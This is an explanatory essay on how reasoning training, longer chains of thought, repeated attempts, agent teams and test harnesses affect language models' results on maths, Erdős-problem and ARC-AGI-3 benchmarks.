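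Researchers compared language models that had been given further training with the base models they started from. The further-trained models did much better with one attempt per problem, but with tens or hundreds of attempts, the base models overtook them on every maths test. On one set of problems, a base model with 32 billion parameters solved about 9 percent more than its further-trained version after 128 attempts. Results were similar for programming and for problems with pictures. In one training run, the share of training problems the model solved at the first attempt rose from 26.1 to 42.5 percent, while the share it could solve within 256 attempts fell.

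A made-up example shows how this can happen. Suppose a base model solves problem A 10 percent of the time and problem B 1 percent of the time. After training, it solves A 90 percent of the time and never solves B. Its average success rate on one attempt rises from 5.5 to 45 percent. But with 256 attempts at each problem, the base model will almost certainly solve A and has a 92 percent chance of solving B, while the trained model solves only A.

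The usual training method favours this outcome. For each problem, the model makes a group of attempts, and each attempt i gets the credit

(rᵢ − r̄) / σ

where rᵢ is 1 if the attempt is right and 0 if it is wrong, r̄ is the group's average and σ is its standard deviation. If one attempt in eight is right, it gets a credit of 2.65 and the others get −0.38 each. If all eight are wrong, every attempt equals the average, and the model learns nothing. For a problem that the model solves 1 percent of the time, this happens in 92 percent of groups. As Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, point out, the problems just beyond the model's ability are the ones that teach it least.

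Yue and colleagues found that a model trained on the written reasoning of a stronger model, a process called distillation, solved more problems than its base model, however many attempts both were given. The stronger model can supply a method that no copy of the base model ever produces.

### Objections to the comparison

With many attempts, a model can reach the right answer by bad reasoning. The answers in AIME, an American school mathematics competition, are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so random guessing would have a 64 percent chance of hitting the right one in 1,024 attempts. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (Wen, Liu and colleagues, 2025) therefore counted an attempt only if both its answer and its reasoning were correct. By this measure, a trained model stayed ahead of its base model on AIME problems from 2024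 and 2025 up to 1,024 attempts.

This objection is good but not conclusive. Another language model judged the reasoning, and people checked only some of its judgements. It may have scored reasoning higher when it was written in the style of its own training. The trained model had no clear advantage on two easier tests and none on Minerva, a set that includes many physics problems. Yue and colleagues had also read some of the solutions themselves. The base model correctly answered 25 of the hardest problems in one set, and for 24 of them it had at least one properly reasoned solution. They found the same pattern in programming, where a lucky guess will hardly ever pass all the tests.

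Other researchers have found conditions under which training does expand the range of problems a model can solve. *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (2025), from Carnegie Mellon University, reports experiments that controlled everything the models learned. Reinforcement learning increased the share of problems solved within 128 attempts only when the earlier training had left room for improvement and the new problems were difficult but not out of reach.

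Cai and colleagues designed their training around that last condition. They gave a model 256 attempts at each problem to find the limit of its ability, had a stronger model write solutions to 20 problems near that limit, and then used ordinary reinforcement learning. They ran this cycle three times. Averaged over five small models, the share of problems solved in 256 attempts was 9.8 points higher than for the base model, while ordinary reinforcement learning alone lowered it by half a point. Because a stronger model supplied some of the solutions, this result is consistent with what Yue and colleagues found about distillation.

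All of these models are small by the standards of 2026, so the results may not hold for the largest ones. But even if Yue and colleagues are right in general, reasoning training is valuable because it lets a model do in one attempt what would otherwise take many attempts and a verifier. AlphaZero's training similarly taught a network to guess immediately what a long search had found.

### Why writing adds depth

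Nearly all of these models are transformers, the same kind of network as the one that played chess without search. A transformer passes each token through a fixed number of layers. GPT-3 has 96, and each layer performs a small fixed number of successive steps. If GPT-3 has to answer a question with a single token, it has the same 96 layers whether the question needs two steps of reasoning or two thousand. A longer question doesn't add successive steps, because the model can process all of its tokens in parallel. Adding parameters to each layer increases the amount of calculation done in parallel, but not the number of successive steps.

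GPT-3 has 96 layers, which limits how many steps it can compute in sequence to produce one token. Written reasoning gets around this limit because each new token becomes part of the input for the next, which returns the last layer's result to the first layer. Over a thousand tokens of reasoning, GPT-3 can run 96,000 layers in sequence with the same parameters.

In *The Parallelism Tradeoff* (2023), William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal proved that a transformer that answers at once can do no more than a circuit of simple gates whose depth stays fixed however long the question is. Most computer scientists believe such circuits cannot solve P-complete problems at every size. If they are right, neither can these transformers. Their *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (2024) shows that letting the model write a few tokens before answering adds little, but that if the number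 of tokens can grow as some fixed power of the problem's length, transformers can solve every problem in P.

If someone follows a list of instructions for rearranging five cups and writes down the new order after each instruction, each step is easy. A transformer that must give the final order immediately has to combine the whole list inside its layers. Most researchers believe that no fixed number of layers is enough for lists of every length.

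These theorems concern what a transformer could do with suitable parameters, but training may not find those parameters. A model with many layers can also handle short lists without writing anything.

*The Serial Scaling Hypothesis* (Liu, Preechakul and colleagues, 2025) argues that many important problems, such as long chains of reasoning and simulations of interacting objects, are inherently serial, and that progress on them will require more successive steps as well as more parallel hardware. It remains a hypothesis because nobody has proved that these problems can't be solved in fewer successive steps. If it is right, faster chips have an advantage over more chips, because a model has to write its reasoning in order.

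### When longer reasoning does harm

A longer chain of reasoning has more places to go wrong. If each step is right 99 percent of the time and the model never detects a mistake, a chain of 100 steps is right 37 percent of the time, and a chain of 500 steps is right less than 1 percent of the time. Extra steps help only if the problem needs them or the model uses them to find its errors.

*Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (Gema and colleagues, 2025) describes tasks on which models do worse when they reason for longer. In one, the model has to count someone's fruits, an apple and an orange, despite being given an irrelevant probability about the variety of apple. Anthropic's Claude models became more distracted by irrelevant details the longer they reasoned. OpenAI's models were less distracted, but tended to apply the solution of a famous problem to any problem that resembled it. The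 researchers chose these tasks to expose failures, so the results don't show that long reasoning usually does harm.

*Don't Overthink It* (Hassid and colleagues, 2025) compared several answers by the same model to the same question. The shortest chains of reasoning were up to 34.5 percent more accurate than the longest. Length may not have caused the errors, since a model whose reasoning has gone wrong will probably write more. The researchers still used this pattern by running several copies at once, stopping them all when the first few had finished, and taking a majority vote among those few answers.

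### Teams of agents

Unlike separate copies, models in a team can build on each other's work. An agent is a model that can take actions, such as searching the web or running a program, and see the results. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared single agents with four kinds of team across 180 combinations of model, team and task. The teams had the same tools and token budget as the single agents.

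A team with a coordinator did about 81 percent better than a single agent at financial analysis, where different members can study different figures at the same time. On a web research task, a team whose members talked directly to each other did 9 percent better than a single agent, and a team with a coordinator gained almost nothing. But on a planning task set in Minecraft, every kind of team did 39 to 70 percent worse than a single agent. Each action in that task changes what the player has available for the next, so there is little work to divide, and the team still has to use part of its budget for messages.

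Kim and colleagues estimate that agents that worked independently multiplied errors by 17, while a coordinator that checked their work kept this to about 4. Teams tended to help less, or do harm, once a single agent could solve about 45 percent of a task. The 45 percent figure comes from a few tasks and the models of 2025, so it may well change. But given the depth of the tasks, we would expect the contrast between divisible and sequential work.

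Copies can still help with a sequential task if they check each step. In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, Meyerson and colleagues (2025) used the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves discs between pegs and which takes 1,048,575 moves with 20 discs. They asked several copies of a small model for each move and accepted an answer only when it was far enough ahead in the vote. Together, the copies completed the puzzle without an error. The experiment closely resembles Bostrom's simulated poodles and has the same weakness, which is that the researchers told the model which strategy to follow.

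### Sixty-eight unsolved problems

Nobody can give a model the strategy for an unsolved problem. Paul Erdős, a twentieth-century mathematician, posed hundreds of problems, and 652 were still open in August 2026. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) describes a test of 68 of these, which the mathematician Thomas Bloom chose for their importance and difficulty. A model has to prove or disprove each statement in Lean, a programming language for proofs. The test is a good place to try extra computation because a computer can check the proofs reliably.

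Five models each attempted all 68 problems once, with up to $300 of computation and 72 hours. GPT-6 Astra, then unreleased, solved two. GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Fable 5 solved none.

The budgets weren't quite equal. Adamczewski and Bloom explain in *FrontierMath Erdős* that they didn't know Astra's price when they ran the test, so they used the price of GPT-5.6 Sol, which turned out to be about half as high. Astra's failed attempts therefore cost around $550 each. Afterwards they counted only solutions that had cost $300 or less, which excluded a third solution at $405. The same budget in dollars also buys different amounts of computation from different models.

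Even so, the test suggests that spending money on a better model can achieve more than spending the same amount on an older one. It doesn't show whether Astra is better because of its size, its training or both. It may also underestimate all five models, because they had to translate their proofs into Lean as well as find them. When an OpenAI model settled another of Erdős's problems, the proof took 18 pages in ordinary mathematical language and 1.2 million lines in Lean.

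Epoch also gave Astra more attempts, many with larger budgets:

| Problem | Attempts that succeeded | Cost of each success |
|---|---|---|
| 74 | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
| 126 | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| 1 | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
| 548 | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 571 | 1 of 3 | $617 |
| 56 other problems | 0 of 172 | |

Again the successes were concentrated in a few problems. Astra solved two problems every time and failed two to five times on each of 56 others. All the attempts together cost over $220,000, about 11 times as much as the benchmark run, and raised the number of solved problems from two to five. The extra attempts clearly helped, since Astra solved problems 548 and 571 only once in three tries. It might also have solved a few of the 56 unsolved problems with more attempts. If Astra had a 20 percent chance of solving a problem on each attempt, it would fail three times in a row about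 half the time.

The copies' solutions varied more than we might expect. Adamczewski and Bloom's first impression was that the six solutions to problem 74 use three different arguments, and that the four solutions to problem 126 also use three. The two solutions to problem 1 are essentially the same.

Astra's agent could delegate work to copies of itself and consult an offline library of 476,000 mathematics papers. In an earlier test on other unsolved problems, neither ability made any difference compared with a simple agent.

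Later results show that 172 failures by one model were weak evidence about the problems themselves. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reports that 17 of the 68 problems had solutions by 29 October 2026, so at least 12 that Astra had failed to solve in Epoch's tests were no longer open. Many of the solutions came from a single OpenAI release of more than 700 proofs. We can't tell how much was due to a better model and how much to more attempts. Adamczewski and Bloom complain that announced successes are "a numerator without a denominator", because companies seldom reveal how many problems they tried or what they spent.

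### One model with two scores

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of simple computer games without instructions, so players have to work out the rules and the goal by trying things. People can solve all the games, but early models could hardly play them. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reports scores of 0.43 percent for GPT-5.5 and 0.18 percent for Anthropic's Opus 4.7.

In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored either 62.7 or 99.9 percent, depending on the harness, the software that connects the model to the game. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* explains the difference. The Standard harness lets a model carry forward only the notes it chooses to keep. The Provider Adapter also preserves the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next and condenses long conversations, so that it can reuse its earlier work. ARC Prize also varied how much Astra reasoned:

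| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Cost | Provider Adapter | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2 percent | $49,791 | 96.7 percent | $23,457 |
| Low | 17.5 percent | $38,166 | 98.0 percent | $21,298 |
| Medium | 38.6 percent | $48,090 | 98.4 percent | $19,285 |
| High | 54.8 percent | $40,705 | 99.9 percent | $18,817 |
| Extra high | 59.3 percent | $37,317 | 98.4 percent | $18,147 |
| Maximum | 62.7 percent | $26,098 | 98.6 percent | $17,332 |

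With the Standard harness, more reasoning usually improved results, although a little reasoning was worse than none. Maximum effort also cost about half as much as no effort, probably because the model wasted fewer moves when it reasoned first. The choice of harness mattered much more than the amount of reasoning. Astra did better at the lowest effort with the Provider Adapter than at the highest effort with the Standard harness.

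The parameters were the same in both cases, so the improvement came from a change in design. It resembles the difference between a mathematician who can reread all of yesterday's work and one who has only a page of notes. The better score also took less computation. On the games that Astra solved with both harnesses, the Provider Adapter used 49 percent fewer tokens and finished 3.7 times as fast.

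The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* quotes François Chollet, a co-founder of ARC Prize, who objects to help from software custom-made for the test but accepts general settings that every customer can use. ARC Prize now reports both scores. The Standard harness is better for comparing different companies' models because it is the same for every model. There is a good case for using the higher score to compare models with people, since the human players could remember their reasoning from one move to the next.
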